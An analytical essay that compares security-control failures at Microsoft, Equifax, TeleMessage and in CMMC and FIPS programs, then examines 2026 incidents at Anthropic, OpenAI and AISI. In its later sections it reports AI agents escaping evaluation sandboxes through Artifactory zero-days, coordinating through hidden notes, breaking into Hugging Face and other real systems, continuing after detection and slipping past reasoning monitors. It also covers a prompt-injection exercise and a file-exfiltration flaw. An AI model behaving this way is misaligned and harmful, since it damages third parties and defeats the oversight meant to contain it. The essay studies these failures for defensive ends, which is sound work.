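The department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to move away from "self-attestation", as its final rule in the Federal Register (2024) puts it. The program has three levels:

- At level 1, companies with less sensitive contract information check themselves against 15 basic requirements every year.
- Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Some companies may still assess themselves, but those with defense-related controlled information need an accredited outside assessor every three years.
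- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and the department's own team does the assessment.

The department planned to start requiring outside assessments at level 2 on November 10, 2026, but suspended the plan on July 13. Self-assessments and selected government assessments continue, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. The department also told its contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). By late October a task force had outlined possible changes, including a narrower restart, but the department had approved none of them, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*.

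Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed the suspension on "prohibitive compliance costs" and a severe shortage of assessors, MeriTalk reported. Neither reason implies that the department trusts self-scores. The claim of a shortage had some basis, since CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* counted only 633 certified assessors in late 2025. By August 2026 the Cyber AB counted more than 1,100, and about 2,000 contractors had passed level 2.

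The complaint about cost is harder to judge. Officials estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. But when the department asked for comments, respondents often complained about the cost of software licenses, specialized systems and paperwork, according to Hive Systems, which cites Federal News Network. Much of that spending meets requirements that have been in contracts for years. Some of it recurs annually, so compliant companies pay it too. But a company that faced a large new bill for controls it had already claimed to have must have scored itself too high.

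Davies also objected that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment captures a single moment while threats keep changing. This limits all the evidence from inspections. Assessors check a company's controls against a list and don't try to break in, so a company can score 110 and still lose its data. But the self-assessments that the department kept use the same list and also capture a single moment. Her objection is therefore a reason to change the standard or test companies more often, but not to prefer the contractor's own score.

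In CyberSheath's 2026 survey, 63% of contractors that had undergone a third-party assessment said they had passed at the first attempt, MeriTalk reported, and nearly all had paid an outside firm to help them prepare. Companies have little reason to book an assessment they expect to fail, so if the rest failed their first attempt, up to 37% had probably overrated their security. They are unlikely to have knowingly misreported it, because an assessor was going to check.

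### Cryptographic modules in the laboratory

The same reasoning applies to companies that sell cryptography to the government. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, such as a chip in a smart card or a software library. US federal agencies may use only modules that meet the FIPS 140 standard. The vendor submits its module to an accredited independent laboratory, and a joint US and Canadian program reviews the result.

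NIST's June 2011 handout, *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, reports figures that NIST collected from the laboratories: 61% of the modules vendors submitted had security flaws, which the vendors corrected during testing. NIST concluded that without the program the government would have had less than an even chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. That conclusion assumes vendors would otherwise have sold the modules unchanged, though some might have found the flaws themselves before release.

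A vendor gains little by hiding a flaw from a laboratory that is about to test for it, so deliberate misreporting probably explains few of the 61%. But the other vendors were not necessarily all overconfident. Some may have submitted unfinished modules and used the laboratory to find their mistakes, since they could fix problems along the way. The handout also doesn't give the severity of the flaws, and the figure is 15 years old.

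These vendors had mostly built what they submitted, whereas many of the controls that defense contractors score are products they bought and then set up and run themselves. MORSECORP, for example, used another company to host its email for more than four years without making sure that the host met the required security standard. Outsiders found serious gaps in both groups, which supports having somebody else check a control whether or not its owner built it.

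Laboratory testing has also been slow. In an April draft, NIST (2026) acknowledges that it has struggled to keep up with the number of modules to review and with how often vendors now release software. A vendor that fixes an approved module may have to get the new version approved too. Until then, a government customer may have to choose between an approved version with a known flaw and a corrected version that is not yet approved.

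## What breach investigations found

Breach investigators can ask people at a company what they had been thinking, which inspection scores rarely show. Official inquiries examined the 2017 breach at Equifax and the 2023 breach at Microsoft in detail. Most of the public evidence about a 2025 breach at TeleMessage, a company that archives messages, comes from journalists.

### Microsoft's old key

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government got into email accounts at 22 organizations and about 500 related personal accounts. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government had set up to investigate major cyber incidents, examined the attack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

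When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system issues a token that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server accepts any token with a valid signature, so anyone who steals the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords. The intruders had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail.

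Microsoft had designed two controls that should have made this key useless against the State Department. One was key rotation, replacing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for its business customers, but staff still did it by hand in the consumer system, which was more than 20 years old. In 2021 the company traced a major outage to the manual process and stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active, and the 2016 key still worked two years later.

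The other control was the check that a consumer key opens only consumer accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had provided a single place to look up the keys of both systems. But it did not properly update the code that programs use to check tokens, so business email accepted tokens signed with either kind of key. Microsoft did not know about the flaw until it investigated the intrusion.

Only the flawed check looks like misplaced trust. Whoever stopped the rotation knew it had stopped, and the Board attributes the long delay in automating it to a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority. The company could have left that known gap open for years without believing it was safe.

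The investigation also shows a hint of overconfidence. For ten days after the State Department reported the intrusion, Microsoft assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or compromised devices. British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices, especially iPhones, based on Microsoft's early advice. Microsoft did not discover until June 26 that someone was forging tokens with Microsoft's key. Its staff may have trusted the identity system too much, or they may just have started with the most common explanation, as most investigators would.

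Microsoft had good reason to expect an attack of this kind. Security researchers link the same group to break-ins at Google in 2009 and at the security company RSA in 2011, and in both cases the attackers went after the systems that establish who a user is. The Board found that the other major cloud providers had changed their designs in response to this threat:

- Google records most credentials in a database when it issues them, so it can recognize one that it never issued. It also rotates keys automatically where it can.
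- Amazon gives each user or role its own keys and signs each request so that the signature authorizes only that action.
- Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys, so a stolen key would not open everyone's accounts.

Google and Amazon also designed their own identity systems, so the comparison with Microsoft provides little evidence about whether a company should build its own. It is more useful for judging whether a company should keep improving its system after attackers have shown how to defeat it. The comparison is weakened by the Board's methods, since it learned about the rivals' controls by interviewing them but examined Microsoft's after a known failure.

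### A customer's alarm

The State Department found the intrusion with a control it had built itself. Its security staff had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access, and had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alert when an unusual application opened a mailbox. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been innocent. The staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day.

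The rule depended on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium license. The Commerce Department had not bought that license. When Microsoft told the department that intruders had been in its mailboxes, the department could not check what they had done, because Microsoft had never collected the data. Microsoft first dated the theft at Commerce to June 21, but logs later showed that the intruders had had access since June 6.

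Few if any other victims had bought the log, and few organizations with access to it analyzed it in detail. Without Big Yellow Taxi, the intruders might have kept reading email for months, and no inquiry would have followed.

### An explanation that Microsoft stopped believing

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published what it called the results of its major technical investigations. It said that a computer in its signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that a file recording the crash had contained the key. It said the intruders had most probably taken the key from that file, using an engineer's account they had already compromised.

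Soon afterwards Microsoft realized that it had never found such a file with the key in it. It admitted this to the Board in November but described the errors as "not material" and left the public explanation unchanged. It corrected the post on March 12, 2024, more than six months after publishing it and after repeated questions from the Board. By then it had worked through many of its 46 hypotheses and still did not know how the intruders had obtained the key.

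Microsoft may have believed the explanation when it published the post, which would make the post a case of overconfidence. But for most of the next six months Microsoft did not believe it, and customers who read the post had no way to tell. MORSECORP similarly left its old score on file after its consultant's warning. A company's public statement is therefore weak evidence of what the company believes when someone later reads it.

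The delay also did practical harm. Customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause could reasonably assume it had closed the hole. They would have judged the risk differently if they had known that Microsoft still hadn't identified the thieves' route.

### Equifax's blind inspector

In 2017 attackers stole personal data on about 148 million people from the credit reporting company Equifax. They broke in through a website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* lists Equifax's "custom-built legacy systems" among the causes, because their age and complexity made security especially difficult.

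The dispute website's vulnerability was in Apache Struts, a free toolkit that many large companies use to build web applications. Struts' maintainers published a fix in March 2017, about two months before the thefts began. Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 people, telling them to install the fix within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on the dispute website, and a scan that should have found the vulnerable software missed it.

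Graeme Payne, the executive responsible for the website, later testified that when Equifax announced the breach, he "wasn't even aware that we were running Apache Struts" there. According to ITAM Review's *Equifax and cybersecurity*, other staff had identified Struts on the system in January 2017, while repairing an earlier flaw, yet were later surprised to find it there. Building the system in-house may have contributed to the breach indirectly, because a company that assembles its own system has to keep its own list of what is in it, and Equifax could not reliably identify which of its systems needed the fix.

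Equifax also had a device that decrypted traffic to and from the website so that other tools could search it for signs of attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate to do this. When the certificate expired, the device let traffic through uninspected by default. The website kept working, so customers had no outage to report, and the detection tools raised no alarms because they could no longer read the traffic.

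The certificate on the device that inspected Equifax's network traffic expired on January 31, 2016, and the House committee found that Equifax could not see what data was leaving for 19 months. GAO, which also investigated, reported that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach and called this a misconfiguration. The SSL Store's *The Equifax Data Breach went undetected for 76 days*, a blog post from a company that sells certificates, objects that "misconfiguration" is too mild a term for letting a certificate expire and not noticing. By either account, the device had stopped inspecting traffic long before the attackers arrived. Equifax's staff discovered the theft on July 29, 2017, almost as soon as they installed a new certificate.

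Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 used to monitor its most important websites. Each certificate carries an expiry date, so a simple list would have exposed the problem. Equifax had also known that its patching was poor. An internal audit in 2015 had found thousands of unrepaired flaws, and managers had recommended automated patching tools by the end of 2016, but the company still had none when the attackers broke in.

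These facts fit neglect better than pride in home-made technology. Somebody at Equifax presumably believed the device was inspecting traffic, but they would have believed the same about any device that nobody tested. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that Equifax said it had identified significant inaccuracies in the committee's account and complained that it had too little time to review the findings.

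### TeleMessage's modified Signal

US government agencies and banks must keep records of official messages, but Signal is designed so that only the people in a conversation have copies of it. TeleMessage sold a modified version of the app that sent a copy of each message to an archive. In spring 2025 a news photographer photographed Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, using it at a cabinet meeting.

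TeleMessage's marketing promised end-to-end encryption from the phone to the customer's archive. The app could have provided this by encrypting the copy of each message so that only the customer could read it. But Micah Lee, a journalist and security engineer, studied the app's source code and found that the copies reached TeleMessage's own server in readable form. The company could read its customers' messages, and so could anyone who broke into the server.

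A hacker had already broken into TeleMessage's server, and told the news site 404 Media that it had taken about 20 minutes. Anyone on the internet could open a debugging page on the server and get a copy of its working memory, which contained fragments of recent messages, usernames and passwords. TeleMessage's owner, Smarsh, suspended the service and brought in an outside security firm.

Signal's encryption did not fail. TeleMessage started from Signal's well-examined design but defeated its purpose by adding an archive server that received messages as readable text, much as Zoom had used a sound cipher badly. As with Zoom, it is hard to call the false claim honest overconfidence, because the engineers who wrote the server must have known what it received. The officials who used the app were the people most likely to have been overconfident, but they had bought it, so they were not overrating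 a control they had built themselves.

### Bad design and controls that had stopped

| | Microsoft | Equifax | TeleMessage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failed controls** | Key rotation, token checks | Patching, traffic inspection | Encryption of archived messages |
| **Who built them** | Microsoft | Equifax, largely from bought and free parts | TeleMessage, on top of Signal's code |
| **What the owner believed** | Knew rotation had stopped, but not that the token check was flawed | Knew patching was weak, and apparently assumed inspection was working | Unclear, but its marketing was false |
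| **Evidence beforehand** | Earlier attacks on identity systems, rivals' changes | A critical audit, expired certificates | Its own source code |
| **Who noticed** | A customer | Its own staff, after renewing a certificate | A hacker and a journalist |

Microsoft's token check and TeleMessage's archive were badly designed from the start. A competent outsider could have found either fault by reading the code, and one careful review might have been enough.

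Equifax's inspection device was different, because nothing suggests that its design was unsound. If an outside firm had tested it in 2015, it would probably have passed, and correctly. But once the certificate expired, that result would no longer have applied. In the earlier arithmetic, *d* is the chance that a test finds a flaw that exists, so *d* is zero for a flaw that starts after the test.

Somebody has to keep checking that the control still runs to catch this kind of failure. Equifax could have sent a harmless imitation of an attack through the device every month and confirmed that an alarm went off. If breakdowns start at random times, a monthly check would find them after about two weeks on average. The tester doesn't need to be independent of the builder, because it takes no judgment to tell whether the alarm went off. Outside reviewers add more when the design itself is in doubt,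 because the builder's own review may rest on the same mistake as the design.

Key rotation at Microsoft falls between the two. The company had turned it off on purpose, so the responsible team would have learned nothing new from a test. An alert about old keys would still have helped by reminding people of a decision that was probably meant to be temporary.

None of the three cases clearly supports the claim that organizations turn down outside checks because they are sure of their own work. Equifax's own auditors had warned the company, but it acted too slowly. Outside assessors had checked Microsoft's cloud services through FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud products, but they didn't catch the flaw that mattered. The Board recommended updating FedRAMP and adding special reviews after serious incidents.

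### What post-mortems leave out

A post-mortem is a written inquiry into how a failure happened, so an identity system that goes a year without a breach doesn't get one. Big Yellow Taxi, a home-made control that worked, entered the public record only because a much larger control had failed.

This makes it impossible to calculate a failure rate from any number of post-mortems. Suppose companies run 1,000 controls, 800 self-built and 200 bought, and 5% of each kind fail. Investigators will write up 40 failures of self-built controls and 10 of bought ones. A reader of all 50 reports would find that four in five breaches involved a self-built control, even though both kinds failed at the same rate. If bought controls failed twice as often, at 10%, self-built ones would still account for 40 of the 60 failures.

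Breach investigations also miss many failures. Investigators study only breaches that somebody noticed and that were serious enough to justify the expense, and they can't always explain the ones they study. Microsoft kept too few logs to establish how its key was stolen, so the lessons from that breach don't cover whatever control failed at that point.

Hindsight also makes warnings seem clearer than they were. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants considered whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who had to decide in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that a flood had happened judged forgoing the precautions negligent. Instructions meant to counteract the effect made no significant difference.

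Breach investigators are in the position of the second group. The Board concluded that the Microsoft intrusion "should never have occurred" and listed several things that would have prevented or limited it. The Board may be right about each one. But in 2021 the people who ran the key system had just seen key rotation contribute to an outage that immediately hurt customers, and they were weighing that against a theft that might never happen. Equifax fired Payne for not forwarding an email about Struts that more than 400 people had received. That email looks like the decisive warning only because the breach followed.

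The State Department's staff could easily have dismissed the alert as another false alarm. If they had, an inquiry would probably have described it as a clear signal that they ignored.

One way to correct for hindsight is to look at what people did before anyone knew the outcome. Google had redesigned its identity system years before the 2023 theft, and Microsoft had automated key rotation for its business customers. Equifax's managers had asked for patching tools. People at all three companies thought these precautions worthwhile beforehand, so the criticism of Microsoft and Equifax does not rest on hindsight alone. The criticism of Payne is harder to defend, unless other executives routinely forwarded such emails.

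### The missing count

To learn whether organizations overrate the controls they build, researchers would have to choose which controls to study before any of them failed. They could take a random sample of organizations and record who built each control, who had last checked it, and whether it was running. They would then ask the people responsible, in confidence, how likely each control was to stop a particular attack. Outside testers who hadn't seen these estimates would try that attack on every control. Researchers could then measure overconfidence directly by comparing the estimates with the results, separately for self-built and bought controls that do the same job and have had similar checks.

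Researchers would also need far fewer controls if they tested them instead of waiting for breaches. If 5% of self-built controls and 3% of bought ones failed in a year, researchers would need to follow about 1,500 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If testers could break 40% of one kind and 30% of the other, researchers would need about 350 of each for the same chance.

Companies have reasons to refuse. A list of weak controls is useful to attackers and lawyers. The firms that volunteered would probably be those with the least to hide. Insurers that cover cyberattacks have some of the data, because they ask clients about their controls and see which clients later make claims. But the clients' answers affect the price of the policy, so they have the same weakness as a defense contractor's self-score.

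The Board made a more modest proposal, that CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, check every year which protections the major cloud providers were using and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. This would cover only a handful of companies and would not record what they believed about their controls. But unlike post-mortems, it would include providers that had not been breached.

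## Containment failures at AI labs in 2026

Between May and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published accounts of AI agents that got around the limits meant to contain them, or that did harm where nobody had set a limit. Like breach inquiries, these accounts start from failures, and each organization was reporting on itself. But they contain enough names and dates to work out which component failed in each case, who built it, who checked it and who noticed the failure.

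### Anthropic's traffic filter

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated second computer that can open only the folders the user selects. Software from Apple or Microsoft runs the virtual machine, but Anthropic itself wrote the egress control, a filter that let traffic out only to approved addresses.

Anthropic's own service was on that list, because Cowork can't work without it. An outsider reported that a user's files could go through the approved address to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter checked where the traffic was going but not whose account would receive it. In the May article with the maxim about the weakest layer, Anthropic called this its most consequential incident. It contrasted the filter with gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software, which had all been dependable.

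This case fits the maxim, but a commercial filter with the same approved list would presumably have let the same files out. The filter worked as designed. Its designers treated an approved address as a safe destination, but approving an address permits everything that anyone can do there. Tests based on the same assumption would have missed this flaw, just as the students in the missile-defense experiment couldn't test for a case they hadn't thought of.

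Anthropic fixed the problem with another filter it built itself, which accepts only requests that carry the session's credentials. The filter has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from those of other customers. Anthropic probably couldn't have bought a finished product to do this. But a competent outsider who read the approved list before launch might have spotted the gap.

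Outsiders also reported several flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. Three of them all arose because Anthropic's startup code acted on material in a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

Anthropic's staff found another serious weakness themselves in a February 2026 exercise. One researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code harmful instructions hidden in what looked like routine work, and Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concluded that only limits on Claude's environment, such as egress controls, would have stopped the attack. Tests run by insiders can therefore reveal serious weaknesses, at least when the insiders' job is to break the system rather than confirm that it works.

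### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must find a piece of information hidden on another machine. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, builds and helps run some of these exercises. Anthropic's released products have safeguards that block hacking. It turns these off for the exercises to learn what the model can do without them, so safety depends on sealing the test environment.

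In the exercises that went wrong, Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection.

Anthropic began looking for incidents only because OpenAI disclosed one of its own on July 21. On July 23, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and started to review 141,006 evaluation runs. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. In the most serious incident, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27. The two affected organizations that it managed to reach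 had not noticed the break-ins.

The prompts are unusually good evidence of what Anthropic believed, because it wrote them before anything had gone wrong and had no audience to reassure. They show that it was wrongly confident that the test environment was sealed. But Irregular had built the environment, so Anthropic had trusted another organization's control without checking it, rather than overrated its own.

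Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, but that in these cases the company left it available unintentionally. Its engineers had invented a company name for one exercise. They normally check that no real company or website uses such a name, but they missed a little-known website, and some models attacked it. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations with thousands of simulations. It now plans a clearer process for agreeing with its customers on each exercise's setup and assumptions.

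One attempt to reach an outside address from inside the environment would have exposed the problem. Reading the records afterwards was a much weaker check. The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, and Anthropic said in August that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. According to Irregular, automated monitors also struggle with these tests because a model doing its assigned hacking looks like an attacker.

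In the earlier arithmetic, the connection test has a *d* close to 1 for this flaw. Like the monthly alarm test that Equifax needed, it doesn't require an independent tester or special skill. Each company could have run it in minutes, but each seems to have assumed that the setup was already right.

### What the first review missed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, added a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own July review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company found them in August while gathering material for an upcoming investigation by METR, an independent evaluation organization.

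Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The July review had found three of the four, so its *d* was about 0.75 for incidents of this kind, or lower if the wider search also missed some. Anthropic designed the wider search itself, and Claude may share blind spots with the Claude models whose transcripts it reviewed.

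Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. In September it admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. It had since rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 still took harmful actions when the signs of a real system were clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly.

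Anthropic's first explanation, in its July post, was more favorable to its own models than the later evidence justified. This looks like overconfidence in its own product, though Anthropic had written the post in a hurry to warn others. It published the correction within six weeks, whereas Microsoft took more than six months to correct its explanation of the stolen key.

Anthropic also tested its newer monitors on the incidents. The ones that block actions as they happen caught this behavior reliably. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to classify the incident as having no real stakes. Anthropic published this unfavorable result, which came from testing its own monitors against a failure it already knew about.

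Anthropic said in its August post that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. A company-wide security effort under way since April had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision first. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The new wording still applies if a misconfigured network makes the old one false.

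### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI had not given the agents' sandboxes direct internet access. To let the agents install software, OpenAI gave them access to its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores and fetches software packages. Artifactory could reach the internet. The agents discovered several zero-days in it, flaws that JFrog didn't know about, and used it to get out of their sandboxes.

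On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's own network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through a product OpenAI had bought. This fits poorly with the idea that the controls an organization builds itself are its weakest.

But OpenAI had chosen to connect Artifactory to both the sandboxes and the internet, and had given many workloads the same login. The package store had become part of the containment for models that were very capable hackers. Ordinary customers may use such a product for years without testing it in that role. OpenAI had therefore built its own containment around a bought component, as with the Codex sandbox on Windows. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but mentions no outside check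 of it before the incident.

OpenAI's staff had several warnings, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
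| July 4–5 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | – | OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and resumed leaving notes | – |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| July 19 | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security tool raised an alert, and responders began stopping the tests |

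The late May sighting came 54 days before OpenAI began shutting down the tests. The leaders who handled the July outage never understood that agents had been exchanging notes or why this mattered. This was a failure to pass on information, and it isn't evidence that those leaders trusted the sandbox too much.

The responders on June 27 knew much more. They traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff let the run continue even though they had just learned that the agents had left the intended exercise. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Perhaps they thought that probing a network was normal in a hacking test.

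The restart on July 7 is the best evidence of overconfidence. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), based on a talk by OpenAI's researchers, reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. It had removed the shared login from new research workloads, blocked the flaw it knew about and restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do. According to OpenAI's log, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service also failed on July 6. But within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet through flaws the repair had not covered.

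OpenAI had good reason to expect more flaws, because the agents had already found more than one in the same product. Three failed attempts to get out were therefore little reassurance. OpenAI could instead have kept the tests off until it had removed Artifactory from the environment, as it eventually did.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and other credentials among its agents' files, realized that the agents were responsible, and contacted Hugging Face again.

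The agents also continued after they were detected on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents gained administrator control of the research cluster.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but it had not turned them on for these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting exactly this kind of behavior, so the result may overstate how well they would catch a new kind.

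An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI has changed its rule for the most severe alerts and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the staff on June 27 would have had trouble justifying their decision, since they had confirmed that the activity was real.

### Deliberate internet access at AISI

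AISI tests other organizations' models, but it had a containment failure itself in July. It gave agents open internet access in some hacking tests so that they would work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also arranged for the developers' safeguards against hacking to be off.

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving one of its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then found that agents had targeted real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, starting on July 25. In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

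The rate differed a lot between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 cases in 43 runs (21%) for Claude Mythos 5. The only other case came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 35 runs (3%).

AISI had left the connection open on purpose, so no component had broken. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear at the time that models trained to behave well needed to be told. AISI was therefore relying partly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's training of their models, a control that turned out to be weak under these conditions.

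AISI knows a lot about containment. In March, it released a test of whether agents can escape their sandboxes. On July 7, less than three weeks before the incident, it published an account of its engineers using AI models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. But a search for misconfigurations won't flag a connection that the institute meant to leave open, so somebody would have had to question the decision to leave it open.

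AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume. With support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring of tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them. Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

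### Google and Meta

Meta also said its models had broken into real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed a similar case. Far fewer details are public about these two cases than about those at the other labs, so they add little about who had checked what.

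The number of labs involved may also exaggerate the number of separate mistakes. Irregular says the exercise that accidentally used a real company's name affected a few of its customers. When one supplier's error reaches several labs, each lab has failed to check the supplier's work, but only one environment was badly configured.

### Tests with no intended way to succeed

At Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI, some agents went out of bounds after getting stuck on their task. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 real ones. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within the rules.

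OpenAI reports that none of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the Artifactory message board. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, but OpenAI describes checking this only as part of its investigation.

An impossible task doesn't justify a break-in, and AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to finish properly. But evaluations are also controls, because labs use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Unfixed faults in these evaluations put extra strain on the containment around them. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution before running it.

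### Who built the parts that failed

| | What failed | Who built it | Who had checked it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Cowork** | The outgoing traffic filter | Anthropic | Apparently only Anthropic | An outsider |
| **Anthropic's hacking tests** | The seal on the test environment | Irregular | Neither company had confirmed that it was sealed | Anthropic, in July and August, after OpenAI's disclosure |
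| **OpenAI's hacking tests** | Artifactory and the network layout around it | JFrog made Artifactory, and OpenAI hosted and connected it | OpenAI | OpenAI, partly from late May and fully on July 20 |
| **AISI's hacking tests** | The decision to allow open internet access | AISI | AISI, for earlier models | AISI's security team, on July 28 |

Only the Cowork filter clearly supports the claim that the part an organization builds itself is the weakest, though the startup flaws in Claude Code also support it because they were in Anthropic's own code. The flaws at OpenAI were in a product it had bought, but OpenAI had given that product a job it was badly suited to. Anthropic had not built the environment that failed in its hacking tests, and the problem at AISI was a policy.

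Even the Cowork comparison doesn't isolate the effect of building a control in-house. gVisor and seccomp do a job that many companies need, while the filter had to enforce rules specific to one new product. The filter was self-built, little tested and doing an unusual job, and one failure isn't enough to tell which of these mattered most.

The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular is the clearest example of an unverified assumption between organizations. AISI's reliance on the developers' training is another. OpenAI similarly assumed that Artifactory, another company's product, would withstand agents that were practicing attacks on software. Buying a control or hiring a specialist doesn't remove the need for checks, and may make them less likely if each side thinks the other has already done them.

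OpenAI staff discounted a genuine alarm on June 27. On July 5 they took the alarm seriously but trusted the repair too much. In a milder case at Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. In these cases the monitoring worked, but people then gave too little weight to what it found. An outside check of the monitoring software alone could have missed that weakness.

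The accounts of the four cases mostly describe checks that nobody thought to make. None of the cases shows a lab turning down an available outside check because it was confident in its own work.

### Did the models outrun a reasonable plan?

The labs' explanation, which doesn't require overconfidence, is that their controls were sensible for the models they had planned for, but models then improved faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly argues that, across the field, rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk.

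The argument is strongest for OpenAI before late May. To get out, the agents had to find flaws that Artifactory's maker didn't know about, and they found them by sharing discoveries across tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. A careful engineer in 2025 might have thought this unlikely. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization.

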